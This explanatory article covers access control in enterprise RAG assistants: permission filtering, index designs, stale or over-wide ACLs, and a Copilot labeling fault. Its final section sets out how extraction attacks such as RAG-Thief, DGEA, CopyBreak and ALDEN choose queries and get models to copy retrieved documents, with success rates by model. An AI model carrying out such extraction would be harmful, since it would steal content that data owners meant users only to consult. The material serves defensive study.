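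The check added about 19 milliseconds to a search. The round trip to the authentication server took about 14 of those and finding the tenant's document store about 5, while evaluating the policy took less than one. Since an answer took several seconds, no user would notice the delay. Arceo and Narsing say that the check did not reduce throughput, but their results are mixed. With 25 simultaneous requests, the client-run system handled 5.4 queries per second without the check and 4.2 with it, while the server-run system went from 2.2 to 2.6. A permission check is unlikely to speed up a server, so much of the variation probably came from OpenAI's response times.

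Moving the loop to the server slowed the system much more, adding about 3 seconds per query and roughly halving throughput at high load. Arceo and Narsing still recommend it, because the client-run system prevented leaks only as long as the client called the search function that checked permissions, and a compromised client could call one that didn't.

But the weakness there is the unchecked search function. If the retrieval service rejected every search without a valid user token, a dishonest client would have no unchecked search to call, wherever the orchestration loop ran. Server-side orchestration can also control tools besides search and keep tenants' stored conversations apart. A company that only wants to keep engineers out of HR's chunks could get most of the protection with a delay of 19 milliseconds instead of the 3 seconds.

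### What the zero depends on

Arceo and Narsing claim more than a good test result. They say that their design guarantees zero leakage for any set of queries, given four assumptions:

- The authentication provider matches each token to the right tenant.
- Each document receives the right owner when it enters the system, and nobody can change that label afterward.
- The model may leak anything it receives, so the system must separate tenants before it builds the context.
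- Where the database applies the permission filter itself, it does so faithfully.

The guarantee follows almost by definition from these assumptions. If the system knows who the user is, every document has the right label and the filter works, the search returns only permitted documents. The third assumption makes the design more demanding because the design can't rely on the model to withhold information. The other three assume away most of the ways permission systems fail in practice, such as a misfiled document or a misconfigured group.

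The experiment adds evidence that the software applies the rule correctly, which is useful because programmers make mistakes in such code. A separate set of 48 policy cases also came out entirely correct. However, the hundreds of probes are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because the filter is deterministic. If it blocks one finance user's search for engineering documents, it will block the next 299 for the same reason. Harder tests would have included documents with the wrong label, expired tokens and users who changed departments during a session.

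The test system was also simpler than the example company's. Each document belonged to one of three tenants, whereas the company has 6,000 chunks that everyone shares and 4,000 that only one group may read. The researchers replaced the identity provider with a mock that matched tokens to tenants. They say that enterprises in several industries use the framework in production, but their figures come from the test system.

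Finally, the guarantee excludes a compromised server process, an insider who operates the infrastructure, and side channels such as response timing. Arceo and Narsing state this exclusion plainly, and it is reasonable for a study of permission checks, but it means the design offers no protection against an attacker in the back end. Every check runs inside the server, which can read all the chunks, so an intruder there can read them without passing any check.

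### Filtering after the search

The simplest way to add permissions to an existing system is to search the whole collection, remove the chunks the user isn't allowed to see, and pass on the rest. Because this can leave too few chunks, the service usually fetches more candidates than it needs. For example, a service that needs 5 chunks and over-fetches by a factor of five retrieves 25.

How well this works depends on how much the user may read. Suppose the example company hires a contractor and lets him read 100 of the 10,000 chunks, or 1 percent. If permission has nothing to do with relevance, each candidate has a 1 percent chance of being one he may read. He can expect

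$$25 \times 0.01 = 0.25$$

permitted chunks per search, and the chance that he gets none at all is

$$0.99^{25} \approx 0.78.$$

| User | Share of chunks permitted | Expected permitted hits among 25 candidates | Chance of none | Candidates needed to expect 5 hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 90% | 22.5 | Practically zero | 6 |
| HR officer | 70% | 17.5 | Practically zero | 8 |
| Contractor | 1% | 0.25 | 78% | 500 |

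The staff would never notice that the filter runs last, because they always have more than enough permitted hits, but the contractor gets nothing from almost four searches in five. Fetching 500 candidates would give him five permitted chunks on average, but the service would have to fetch a little over 900 to be 95 percent sure of finding at least five.

Arceo and Narsing measured the same effect using sqlite-vec, a database extension that requires OGX to filter after the search. They fetched five times as many candidates as needed and recorded recall, which here means the share of the five best permitted chunks that the search returned.

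| Chunks in the collection | Recall | Time per filtered search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.000 | 3.8 ms |
| 1,000 | 0.100 | 3.9 ms |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 5.2 ms |
| 50,000 | 0.002 | 11.4 ms |

At a recall of 0.002, a user who should get five chunks per search gets an average of one chunk per hundred searches. Nothing leaked at any size, and the searches stayed fast, so an operator who monitored only security and speed would have seen no problem.

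The study's recall figures are lower than the contractor's. In a collection of 10,000 chunks, the study measured a recall of 0.010, while his 0.25 hits out of a desired 5 give 0.05. Arceo and Narsing do not say what share of the chunks their user could read, so an exact comparison is impossible. Their four values equal 100 divided by the number of chunks in the collection. Recall would fall in that proportion if the number of permitted chunks stayed the same while the collection grew, as happens to a small tenant on a growing shared system.

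Real searches will do better or worse than the calculation, because permission and relevance are rarely independent. If the contractor asks about his own project, the chunks he may read are likely to rank near the top. If he asks about a topic the engineers have written hundreds of pages about, their chunks may fill all 25 places.

Filtering after retrieval can make the assistant miss answers, but it doesn't leak documents provided the service removes the forbidden chunks before anything else reads them. This leaves aside whether a missing answer can itself reveal something. The indirect risk is that people respond to missing answers by widening access. A manager who hears that a contractor can't find anything may well give him a role with broader permissions.

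### Filtering before and during the search

A system can instead find the chunks that the user may read and search only those. For the contractor, it would compare the question with 100 embeddings and return the closest five. The result is exact and takes very little computation. Users like the contractor, who get the worst results when the system filters after searching, need the least computation with this method.

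For the engineer, the same method means comparing the question with 9,000 embeddings. A computer can do that quickly, but a company with 50 million chunks would not want to compare them all for every question. Large vector databases avoid this by using an approximate index. A common type, HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), links each embedding to some of its neighbors. A search starts at one embedding, moves repeatedly to a neighbor closer to the question, and keeps a list of the best candidates found so far. It visits a small part of the collection and usually finds the nearest embeddings.

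Permissions interfere with this kind of search. If the search skips forbidden chunks, it may miss permitted chunks that can be reached only through them. If it traverses forbidden chunks without returning them, it mostly processes chunks the user will never see. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra, 2026) describes two designs that filter during the search and adapt the index to support this. ACORN gives each embedding a longer list of neighbors, so that the permitted ones remain connected when the search ignores the rest. Filtered-DiskANN adds links between embeddings that have the same label.

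Han and colleagues also estimate how much more searching an ordinary index requires for a user with narrow rights. They divide the number of chunks in the index by the number the user may read, and lengthen the candidate list by that factor, which is 100 for the contractor. A search for 5 chunks typically keeps a list of 25 to 50 candidates, so his would need 2,500 to 5,000, up to half the collection. Comparing the query directly with his 100 chunks would then be quicker than using the index.

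Arceo and Narsing recommend databases that apply the permission filter as part of the search, a technique called predicate pushdown. They name pgvector (a PostgreSQL extension), Qdrant and Milvus, and say such databases keep recall at 1.000 for every collection size, although the detailed scaling results they report all come from sqlite-vec. OGX filters the results again after the search, so a database that mishandled the filter would lose answers but should not leak chunks.

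Operators should verify the recall figure themselves. Zhong and colleagues also ran their experiments on pgvector, with an HNSW index and PostgreSQL's row-level security, and they use that combination as their example of filtering *after* the search. In both accounts the database receives the access rule, but the index and settings determine whether it applies the rule before or after choosing candidates. An operator cannot tell which from the feature's name. A simple test is to sign in as the user with the fewest rights and ask about a document that user is allowed to read.

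### Separate indexes and access-aware indexes

Another solution is to build a separate index for each group, containing only what that group may read. Searches then need no permission filter, so a programmer can't leak documents by forgetting to add one. The service still has to send each user to the right index.

Keeping a separate index for each role duplicates every chunk that more than one role can read. At the example company, the engineers' index would hold 9,000 chunks, HR's 7,000, the other employees' 6,000 and the contractor's 100. That makes 22,100 entries for 10,000 chunks, or 2.2 times the storage of a single index. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, where many roles overlapped, one index per role took 27 times the storage of a single shared index. Building an index for each user or each combination of roles took more than 50 times the storage of role indexes but made searches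 less than twice as fast.

HoneyBee, the system that Zhong and colleagues built, looks for a compromise. An administrator sets a limit on storage and a minimum for recall, and the system divides the collection into partitions that may overlap. Formally, it looks for the set of partitions $\Pi$ that solves

$$\min_{\Pi} \ \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u \in U} C(\Pi, u) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{\sum_i |\pi_i|}{|D|} \le \alpha, \quad \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u \in U} R(\Pi, u) \ge \epsilon.$$

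Here $U$ is the set of users, $C$ is the cost of a user's search, $R$ is its recall and $\pi_i$ is one partition. The administrator chooses $\alpha$, the storage allowed as a multiple of the collection's size, and $\epsilon$, the lowest acceptable average recall. Finding the best solution is computationally infeasible for large collections, so HoneyBee builds a good one step by step. It then records which partitions each combination of roles needs, and a search visits only those.

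Zhong and colleagues report searches up to 6 times faster than with row-level security on a shared index, using 1.4 times the storage. The recall limit applies only to the average, so if an administrator sets it at 0.95, a company with 99 engineers and one contractor could meet it even if the contractor's searches found nothing. Anyone who uses such a system for permissions should also check the recall of the worst-served role.

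Han and colleagues first sort the chunks into smaller blocks, each containing chunks that exactly the same roles may read. If the contractor's 100 chunks all come from engineering's documents, the example company has four blocks: 6,000 chunks for the whole staff, 2,900 for engineers only, 100 for engineers and the contractor, and 1,000 for HR. No chunk appears twice. An engineer's search covers three blocks and merges the results, and the contractor's covers one.

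With four blocks this is close to ideal, but the number of blocks can grow quickly. Ten roles allow up to 1,023 combinations, and searching hundreds of small blocks is slow. Han and colleagues' system, VEDA, therefore copies some blocks and merges others. Copying a block uses extra storage but adds no chunks that the role may not read. Merging two blocks uses no extra storage, but the merged block may contain chunks that some of its users must not see. In their worked example, with 10,000 chunks and three roles, a full index for each role takes 1.5 times the original storage, while selective copying takes 1.2 times.

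The search then starts with the indexes that contain only permitted chunks, which supply a provisional top 5. The system widens its search of a mixed index only if that index seems to contain a chunk closer to the query than the fifth. By the researchers' own measurements, VEDA answers queries 9 to 43 times as fast as HoneyBee when each query uses a single role. They also find that a single shared index with a filter is more efficient for users who are allowed to read most of the collection, which is consistent with the engineer's numbers above.

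Both systems mainly save time and storage, and both still need a permission check. A mixed index still needs a filter, and a mistake in the record of who may search which partition would have the same effect as one in an ACL. Each duplicate chunk is also another copy to remove when somebody loses access. Han and colleagues do see an advantage for partitions here, because such a change can be handled within the affected partitions, whereas removing many embeddings from one large graph can disconnect it and force a rebuild.

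A company the size of the one in the example hardly needs an index. It could compare each question with every permitted embedding and keep the rule in its simplest form. The more elaborate methods are for collections of millions of chunks, where an operator might otherwise be tempted to give up recall or the filter.

### Systems that follow links

Some RAG systems keep a knowledge graph, which records the people, projects and other things mentioned in the documents and the links between them. A vector search finds a few starting points, and the system then follows their links to collect related material that the vector search alone would have missed.

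A permission check on the first search doesn't cover what the second step retrieves by following links in the graph. Suppose an engineer asks who is responsible for the new product line. The search returns a page from the staff directory, which she may read, and the page names her manager. The graph links the manager to the salary memo because the memo mentions him. If the system treats anything connected to a permitted chunk as permitted, the memo enters the engineer's context although she never asked about pay.

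If each item has 10 links and the system follows them for two steps from 5 starting points, it can reach up to 50 items in the first step and another 500 in the second. The search checked permissions only for the 5 starting points, which leaves up to 550 items unchecked. HR owns a tenth of the example company's chunks, so if links were unrelated to department, about 55 of those 550 items would be HR's.

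Thornton's *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG* (2026) studies this kind of leak, from the first vector search into the graph. His defense, as Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) summarize it in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, is to enforce authorization at every hop, meaning every time the system follows a link. For a path that runs from a starting point $d_0$ through $d_1$ and so on to $d_n$, the rule becomes

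$$P(u, d_i) = \text{permit} \quad \text{for every } i = 0, 1, \dots, n.$$

If the system removes forbidden items only after collecting everything, the memo's text stays out of the context, but the system can still follow links from the memo to other documents. Suppose the memo also mentions a plan to close an office, and a link leads from that plan to the lease, which all staff may read. The engineer would then receive the lease in reply to a question about her manager, and she might wonder why. Checking permissions at each step stops the search at the memo, before it reaches the lease.

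The links need permissions too. For example, the engineer may be allowed to read an employee's directory entry and HR's public contact page, but not to learn from a link between them that HR is investigating that employee. The simplest policy is to let a user follow a link only if she may read the document the system extracted it from.

Strict checks have the same drawback here as in the vector index. The contractor may be allowed to read so few documents that the part of the graph he can access is split into small, disconnected groups, and following links adds little to what the first search found.

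## Permissions that are copied, out of date or too wide

A permission filter can work as designed and still return the salary memo to an engineer, because it only checks her identity against a record of who may read the memo. In many RAG systems, that record is a copy, stored in the index, of the ACL kept with the original file in a system such as Microsoft SharePoint. The copy may be hours or days old. The original ACL may also be wrong, for example because somebody once shared a folder too widely.

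### How an ACL reaches a chunk

Microsoft's documentation for Azure AI Search describes how a feature still in preview copies permissions from SharePoint. A SharePoint file normally inherits its permissions from its folder, the folder from its library and the library from its site. When the indexer reads the salary memo, it collects the user and group identifiers at each level and works out who can open the file. It then writes the lists into two fields on each of the memo's eight chunks.

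When a user searches, Microsoft's service compares the user and group identifiers in their sign-in token with those two fields. It may query SharePoint to find which of a site's own groups the user belongs to, but it reads the file's permissions from the copy in the index.

Some permissions aren't copied. The preview doesn't support links that open a file to everyone in the organization, so people who rely on such a link for access won't find the file in a search. It also doesn't apply SharePoint's information management policies, some of which restrict access, so a search could return a file that SharePoint would block the user from opening.

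A developer's mistake can likewise hide too much or too little. If the developer forgets to copy the ACL fields onto the chunks, people entitled to read those chunks can't retrieve them. If the developer forgets to copy the sensitivity label (a tag such as "confidential" that a company attaches rules to), the search doesn't filter the chunks by label. Users will complain about the first mistake but probably not the second.

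An administrator can also switch off the copied permissions. The connectors that bring data from outside systems such as Jira into Microsoft 365 Copilot have an "Allow everyone" setting. According to Microsoft, this setting makes every item in the connection's index visible to all users, including those who can't open it in the source system.

The copying program itself needs wide rights. For SharePoint ACLs, Microsoft requires it to have either full control of all sites or a narrower grant for chosen ones. Microsoft (2026) calls it a common anti-pattern to give such programs read access to every site.

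### The hours after a revocation

Suppose the example company copies permissions every night at 02:00, and each run takes 40 minutes. An HR officer moves to engineering on a Monday.

| Time | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | An administrator moves her from the HR group to the engineering group | SharePoint applies the change |
| Monday 09:05 | She tries to open the salary memo | SharePoint refuses |
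| Monday 09:06 | She asks the assistant about raises | The index still lists her under HR, and the search returns the memo's chunks |
| Tuesday 02:40 | The nightly run ends | The search stops returning the memo to her |

Her access through the index lasts 17 hours and 40 minutes too long. During that time she also can't find engineering's 3,000 chunks. She will probably report the missing chunks, but she has no reason to report that she can still see the memo.

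If runs start every $T$ hours and take $d$ hours, and each run reads permissions at its start and applies them at its end, a revocation takes between $d$ and $T + d$ hours to reach the index. For revocations at random times the average is

$$\frac{T}{2} + d,$$

or 12 hours and 40 minutes here. Real revocations tend to happen during office hours, so a nightly run leaves the old permissions in force for the rest of the working day.

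The interval between permission updates varies widely by product. Google Cloud lets customers of Gemini Enterprise, its workplace assistant, copy identity data as often as every 30 minutes or as rarely as every 7 days. DataRobot's *ACL hydration* gives a delay of about one minute for early versions of its feature and calls 10 minutes or more unacceptable. Microsoft warned of delays of up to 24 hours for its Copilot connectors, because they updated permissions only when they reread the whole source. In *Support permission sync missed in incremental crawl* (2025), Microsoft announced more frequent updates, with general release in July 2026.

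The source system's request limits restrict how often all the permissions can be reread. Merge, a company that connects software products to each other's data, gives SharePoint's limit as 5,000 requests an hour for single ACLs in *Understanding Access Control Lists (ACLs)* (2025). If every document had eight chunks, like the memo, the example company would have 1,250 documents and could reread all their ACLs in 15 minutes. A company with a million documents would need 200 hours, more than eight days.

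Products therefore fetch only what has changed in the source since the last run. The Azure AI Search indexer detects permission changes on files that have their own permissions, but not on a folder, library or site from which files inherit theirs. If the company removes one person from the HR folder, the memo's chunks keep the old permissions, however often the indexer runs, until somebody edits the memo or an administrator orders a refresh. Changing a folder's permissions is a natural way to revoke access to many files at once, so operators should test that case.

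Changes to group membership can add another delay, because the company's login service, the source system and the index may each hold a copy of the membership list. *Gemini Enterprise*, a configuration guide on Google's developer forum, puts the delay for group changes in Microsoft's login service at about an hour.

An index can also pair new text with old permissions. Suppose an HR officer adds a list of planned layoffs to a document that all staff may read, and restricts the document to HR a minute later. If the index picks up the new text but the permission update fails, every employee can search the list. Merge recommends storing each version of a file with the permissions it had at that time, and leaves customers to decide whether to show the old version or the new one. In this example, showing the old version is safer because all staff could already read it.

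### Asking the source

A system can instead check permissions with the source when the user asks a question. AWS's *Access Control Lists awareness enablement* describes a hosted service that filters the search by the copied ACLs, then calls the source to confirm that the user may still read each document it found. The live check works for SharePoint, OneDrive, Google Drive and Confluence. It doesn't work for files in Amazon's own S3 storage, because the customer supplies those permissions in a configuration file and there is no live permission system to check.

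AWS's *Document-level access controls* puts the remaining delay for SharePoint at typically about two minutes, so the former HR officer who asks about raises at 09:06 would normally get nothing from the memo. But the live check can only remove documents from the results. It can't restore Engineering's chunks, which the copied ACLs exclude before the check begins, so they stay hidden from her until Tuesday.

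The assistant also depends on SharePoint being available. AWS's service withholds a document whenever it can't complete the check, so an expired certificate can block access for every user. According to AWS's overview, the service returns an error that identifies such a failure, but according to its SharePoint page, misconfigurations produce no explicit error and the documents are just missing. An employee could easily take an empty result to mean that the company has no policy on the subject.

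Merge and DataRobot accept the opposite risk. Merge supplies data even when a sync has failed and leaves stricter behavior to the customer. DataRobot applies the last permissions it retrieved, whether or not its synchronization is working. If the example company did the same and Monday night's run failed, the former HR officer would keep her access for another day while the assistant appeared to work normally.

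The third option is to leave the documents where they are and send the search to the source. Microsoft "strongly recommends" this for SharePoint content because permissions, labels, shared links and policies then apply without being copied. It charges separately for the service. Google Cloud offers this as data federation, but warns that search quality may be lower without an index.

| | Periodic copy | Copy and live check | Search at the source |
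|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation takes effect | After the next successful run | In about two minutes, for SharePoint on AWS | When the source applies it |
| New permission takes effect | After the next successful run | After the next successful run | When the source applies it |
| Extra delay per question | None | A call to the source | The whole search waits for the source |
| If the source is down | Old permissions stay in force | Affected documents disappear | No results |

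The example company could reasonably mix these approaches. It could use stored permissions for the 6,000 chunks that all staff may read, because an old permission does little harm there and people will want the assistant to work when SharePoint is down. For HR's 1,000 chunks, it could withhold answers when it can't check current permissions, because answering the wrong person is worse than not answering.

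Permission filtering doesn't protect documents if the application identifies the wrong user. AWS calls its feature "ACL-aware filtering, not a security boundary", because the service trusts the email address that the application supplies. If the company gives a departed HR director's address to a new employee, the copied permissions may give that employee the director's access. AWS makes the customer responsible for catching this.

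### Deleted files and text made from other text

People often delete a file to revoke access to it. Someone who puts the salary memo in an all-staff folder by mistake will probably delete it as soon as they notice. If the indexer ran before the deletion, the index now holds eight chunks of the memo that everyone is allowed to read, and the original file is no longer there as a reminder.

Google Cloud's incremental sync, which runs every three hours by default, picks up new and edited documents but not deletions. Only a full sync picks up deletions, and customers can schedule it as rarely as once a week. Microsoft encourages administrators to schedule Copilot connector crawls less than 14 days apart to detect deletions sooner. Customers who write their own connectors must send a separate command for each deletion. Microsoft's *Full refresh of custom connectors datasource* (2025) describes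 a feature, still in development, that would remove deleted items automatically.

Text made from several documents has no original ACL to copy. For example, a program may put short documents together into one chunk, or a model may write an answer from five chunks. A safe rule is that only someone who may read every source may read the result. If a text $y$ draws on documents $d_1, \dots, d_m$, then

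$$\text{readers}(y) \subseteq \bigcap_{i=1}^{m} \text{readers}(d_i).$$

A chunk that combines an engineering document with an HR document would then be readable only by people in both groups, and the example company may have no such people. Letting either group read it would leak the other group's text, so the indexer should not combine documents with different ACLs.

The same rule applies to answers, but a system that stores an answer may not record which documents were used to produce it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* distinguishes seven states of information, including retrieved, generated and remembered, and argues that traditional data governance covers only the first state, collected information.

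An answer cache shows the danger. Suppose the company saves answers to common questions so that it doesn't pay the model twice. An HR officer asks about next year's raises at 10:00, and an engineer asks the same question at 10:05. If the cache looks only at the wording, she gets the officer's answer. The retrieval service never runs, so neither does its permission check. To prevent this, the cache can store the list of source documents with each answer and check the new reader's rights to all of them. (Even then, the speed of a cached reply may reveal that someone asked before.)

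Saved summaries have a similar problem. When a user saves a summary of the memo in a project folder, the summary takes on the folder's permissions, and the next indexing run treats it as an ordinary document. Logs usually have their own permissions too, set for the people who maintain the system.

Conversation memory is less dangerous if it belongs to one person. OpenAI says that when a user has Memory enabled, ChatGPT may use information it reads through connected Google apps to personalize itself for that user. The user was allowed to read the text at the time, so she learns nothing new from the memory. However, the memory may outlast her permission, and an attacker who takes over her session could then obtain text that the source would no longer release. A memory shared by a whole team would need the same check as the cache.

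### Files that nobody would have found

Even if every copied permission is up to date and every check works, the engineer may still receive the salary memo because somebody gave all staff access to the folder years ago. Security specialists call this over-sharing.

*A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026), an article in Fortune, discusses a comedy sketch in which an employee named Brenda asks Copilot for help with her goals. Copilot draws on a restructuring file marked "Don't Share" and tells her that her job ends in February. Brenda is fictional, but Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, told Fortune that his company had seen many cases of AI agents revealing material information to employees who should not have had access to it.

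Microsoft says Copilot shows users only organizational data they already have permission to view. That is a real limit, so the fault in Brenda's case would lie with whoever set the file's permissions. Microsoft also acknowledges that over-sharing is among the most common risks companies face when they introduce Copilot.

Bargury argues that permission systems relied on effort to deter curious people, and that agents "don't get frustrated or tired". At the example company, the 6,000 chunks open to all staff come from 750 documents of eight chunks each. An employee who opened these documents in random order, at one a minute, would need about six hours on average to find a misplaced salary memo, but she could find it by asking the assistant one question.

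Keyword search had already removed much of that effort, so the change is smaller than the comparison with opening files by hand suggests. But someone using keyword search still has to look for the memo and guess a word in it, and Brenda wasn't looking for anything. A RAG system can show a confidential file to an employee who asked an innocent question, so leaks can involve honest employees as well as those who go looking for secrets.

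Bargury's preferred remedy is to monitor agents. People Matters also quoted him comparing keeping sensitive data out of their reach to "a game of Whac-a-Mole" and urging companies to detect such activity and react fast. Zenity sells products for policing AI agents, so it gains from that advice. Monitoring can reveal a badly shared folder, but usually only after someone has read the salaries in it. Correcting the folder's permissions can be tedious, but it prevents that.

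Companies that need time for that work can hide whole sites from search with Microsoft's Restricted Content Discovery. In July, Microsoft tightened the setting so that content from restricted sites no longer appears in Copilot or Microsoft 365 search (Microsoft, 2026). Previously, files that a user had recently viewed, edited or shared could still appear, according to Collab365's *Microsoft tightens SharePoint restricted content discovery for Copilot*. The setting does not change permissions, so an employee with a direct link can still open the file. It only makes files hard to find again, which is useful for a few months but a poor permanent arrangement. Redmond (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026*, calls the lack of such guardrails at Copilot's launch "staggering".

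The data on how common this problem is are much weaker than the warnings about it. *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (Palmer, 2026) reports a survey of security leaders in which two-thirds of organizations had delayed or canceled Copilot because it might expose confidential data. The survey came from CoreView, which sells software for managing Microsoft 365 and benefits from such concern. It measured concern, not the number of files with the wrong permissions, and Bargury gave no count for the "many cases" he

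 described.

A company can get a better figure for itself by listing its 50 most sensitive documents and counting, for each, the people who can open it but have no reason to. A tester could then sign in as an ordinary employee and ask the assistant about salaries, layoffs and disciplinary cases to see which of those documents turn up.

### The confidential-email fault

Companies can also use labels to limit what an assistant reads. In Microsoft 365, an administrator can set a data loss prevention policy that keeps Copilot from using text labeled "confidential", even when the user is allowed to read it.

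In early 2026 that rule failed for part of Outlook. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* quotes Microsoft's advisory, which said that Copilot Chat was "incorrectly" processing emails with a confidential label. A code error let it pick up items in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders despite the policy. Sent messages often quote the emails they answer, so Copilot Chat probably processed other people's words too.

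In ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, Microsoft said that the fault gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorized to see, and that its access controls and data protection policies "remained intact". That is fair for the access controls, but the protection policy remained intact only in the sense that nobody had changed it, since Copilot was not applying it in those two folders.

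A notice about the fault also appeared on an IT support dashboard at NHS England, part of Britain's health service. Shrivastava (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Chat exposes confidential emails of users*, cites a BBC report in which the NHS said the emails stayed with their authors and no patient data was exposed. Knutsson, in *Why the Microsoft 365 Copilot bug matters for data security*, notes that Microsoft has not disclosed how many organizations the fault affected.

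The start date is also uncertain. ITPro and TechRadar report that the problem was first identified on January 21, while Knutsson reports that it began that day. If ITPro and TechRadar are right, the fault may be older. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) records that Microsoft was rolling out the fix by February 10. It also describes a later test with a labeled email about an invented "Project Bunny", in which Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the contents.

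The fault did little harm to a user working alone, since Copilot was summarizing mail she had written herself. It was more dangerous if an attacker could steer her session, because an attack like SearchLeak could pick up text in the model's context. The policy is supposed to keep labeled text out of that context, but for at least 20 days it did not protect confidential messages in those two folders, although their permissions were correct throughout.

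## Extracting the collection through ordinary questions

Even when every permission is correct, an employee can use the assistant to copy documents that the company only meant her to consult. The engineer is allowed to read 9,000 of the 10,000 chunks, but the company expects her to look up a few at a time. If she asks enough questions and saves the answers, she can copy most of the 9,000 to her own laptop. Researchers call a series of questions designed to do this an extraction attack.

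The attack is more useful when the assistant is the only way to reach the documents, because someone who can open the original files could copy them much faster. For example, a legal publisher might sell answers based on its commentaries but not the commentaries themselves, and a competitor could subscribe for a month and try to collect them. The attack may also help someone who can open the files, if the company monitors SharePoint for bulk downloads but doesn't monitor the assistant.

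Each question has to meet two conditions. The search must return chunks that the attacker doesn't have yet, and the model must reproduce them in its answer. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LeakDojo*, measured the two separately, using six attacks, four document collections and 14 language models, with 200 questions per attack. They found that the overall leakage was close to a simple product:

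$$\text{leakage} \approx \text{share of results that are new} \times \text{share of questions that make the model copy}.$$

They counted a question as successful if the answer reproduced more than about half of at least one retrieved chunk.

TGTB, an attack from 2024, combines random web text with a request to repeat the context. Against a collection of emails from the energy company Enron, about 87 percent of its results were new, whichever model wrote the answers. Gemini 3 Flash copied text in response to 88.5 percent of the questions, while Qwen-3-235B did so for 0.5 percent. Overall leakage was 72.3 percent with Gemini and 0.5 percent with Qwen.

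But a company can't rely on choosing a model that refuses. The same Qwen model copied emails in response to 98.5 percent of the questions from RAG-Thief, another attack, which words the request differently. The models that scored higher on an instruction-following test also tended to leak more, although the correlation was only moderate (0.58).

### How many questions it takes

The engineer's minimum of 1,800 questions assumes that no chunk ever appears twice. If each search instead returned 5 of her chunks at random, the share she could expect to have after $n$ questions would be

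$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{5}{9{,}000}\right)^n.$$

She would have half the chunks after about 1,250 questions and 90 percent after about 4,100. The last few chunks take the longest because by then almost every result is a repeat, and she would need more than 17,000 questions to expect a complete copy.

A program can ask that many questions cheaply. In *ALDEN*, Lyu, He and colleagues (2026) needed 20 to 26 seconds per question, including the time to write it and receive the answer. At 26 seconds each, 4,100 questions would take about 30 hours. They estimated that GPT-4o mini could write 250 questions for about 2 cents, so writing 4,100 would cost less than 40 cents, and the company would pay for the answers.

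Real searches return some chunks more often than others, which usually slows the attacker down. A general project overview may rank near the top for hundreds of questions, while a table of part numbers appears only when someone asks about those parts. An attacker who doesn't know what the collection contains will also ask many questions about the same few subjects. Some indexers make neighboring chunks overlap, so even a new chunk contains some text the attacker already has.

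Zhang and colleagues ran one attack, Pirates of the RAG (PoR), for up to 6,000 questions. It covered 47.0 percent of the collection after 1,000. If the questions had retrieved documents at random, each further 1,000 would have found 47 percent of the remaining documents, and coverage would have reached 98 percent after 6,000. It actually reached 83.7 percent, and the last 1,000 questions added only 1.5 percentage points. Most companies would still consider the loss of that many documents serious.

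An attacker interested in one subject needs far fewer questions, as few as 16 for a new product whose documentation fills 80 chunks. Lyu and colleagues also used their attack to extract personal details from the Enron emails. When ChatGPT-4 wrote the answers, 93.0 percent of the questions yielded at least one detail, such as a phone number or email address.

### Choosing the next question

Most extraction attacks include a request to copy the context and differ mainly in how they choose what to ask about. Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, compared six such attacks under four defenses. They tested the attacks on collections of medical conversations, Enron emails, text from *Harry Potter* and encyclopedia entries on Pokémon.

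The simplest method is to send random text. Coşğun, Küpçü and colleagues (2026) report in *SNAPRAG* that the first attacks, in 2024, used passages from a large web archive or questions from a public dataset, and did not adapt to what they had already recovered. Random text works because a plain top-k search always returns something, even if the question has little to do with the collection. But the text needs to vary. When Qi and colleagues had a language model write random sentences, most of the results were repeats, probably because the same prompt kept producing similar sentences.

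The Dynamic Greedy Embedding Attack (DGEA), also from 2024, finds a point far from the embeddings of all the chunks it has recovered so far, then replaces words and word fragments in its question until the question's embedding lies close to that point. The resulting text is usually gibberish, but the embedding service still embeds it and the search returns the nearest chunks. The attacker has to use the same embedding model as the target, because a point that is far from the recovered chunks in one model's embeddings may not be in another's. Qi and colleagues found that DGEA retrieved far fewer new chunks when the two models differed.

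CopyBreak exploits the way indexers split documents into chunks. When it recovers a chunk, it has a language model guess the text just before or after it, and uses the guess as the next question. If a chunk ends in the middle of a test procedure, a plausible next step is likely to retrieve the following chunk. The attack occasionally switches to an unrelated subject to avoid getting stuck in one document. RAG-Thief, described in an earlier version of the CopyBreak preprint, also continues recovered passages.

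In the IKEA attack, the attacker starts with a list of topics that might occur in the collection and asks about one of them as an ordinary user would, without requesting a copy of anything. An informative answer makes the attack more likely to choose related topics, while a refusal or an answer with no relevant information makes it less likely to do so. For example, an engineer using this method might begin with pumps, move on to seals when an answer mentions them, and drop electric motors after two empty replies.

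Qi and colleagues noticed that these attacks often use repetitive questions. The adaptive attacks try to avoid chunks they have already recovered, but they do nothing to avoid repeating earlier questions. Making each new question differ from the previous ones improved all six attacks.

ALDEN, the attack by Lyu and colleagues, groups keywords from the answers into topics and uses the size of each group to estimate how much of the collection deals with that topic. It gradually gives less weight to topics it has asked about often, and picks new ones that are far apart in meaning. Each question returned 3 chunks, so 250 questions could retrieve at most 750. On medical dialogues with ChatGPT-4, ALDEN recovered 688 different chunks, compared with 475 for PoR and 378 for RAG-Thief. ALDEN did only slightly better when given the true distribution of topics, so keeping the collection's subject matter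 secret would probably not help much.

SNAPRAG creates new questions by replacing some of the words in a recovered chunk until its embedding is a set distance from the original chunk and from earlier questions. It makes several versions at different distances and sends the most distant first. Like DGEA, it searches unexplored regions, but it starts from real text in the collection and does not require knowledge of the target's embedding model.

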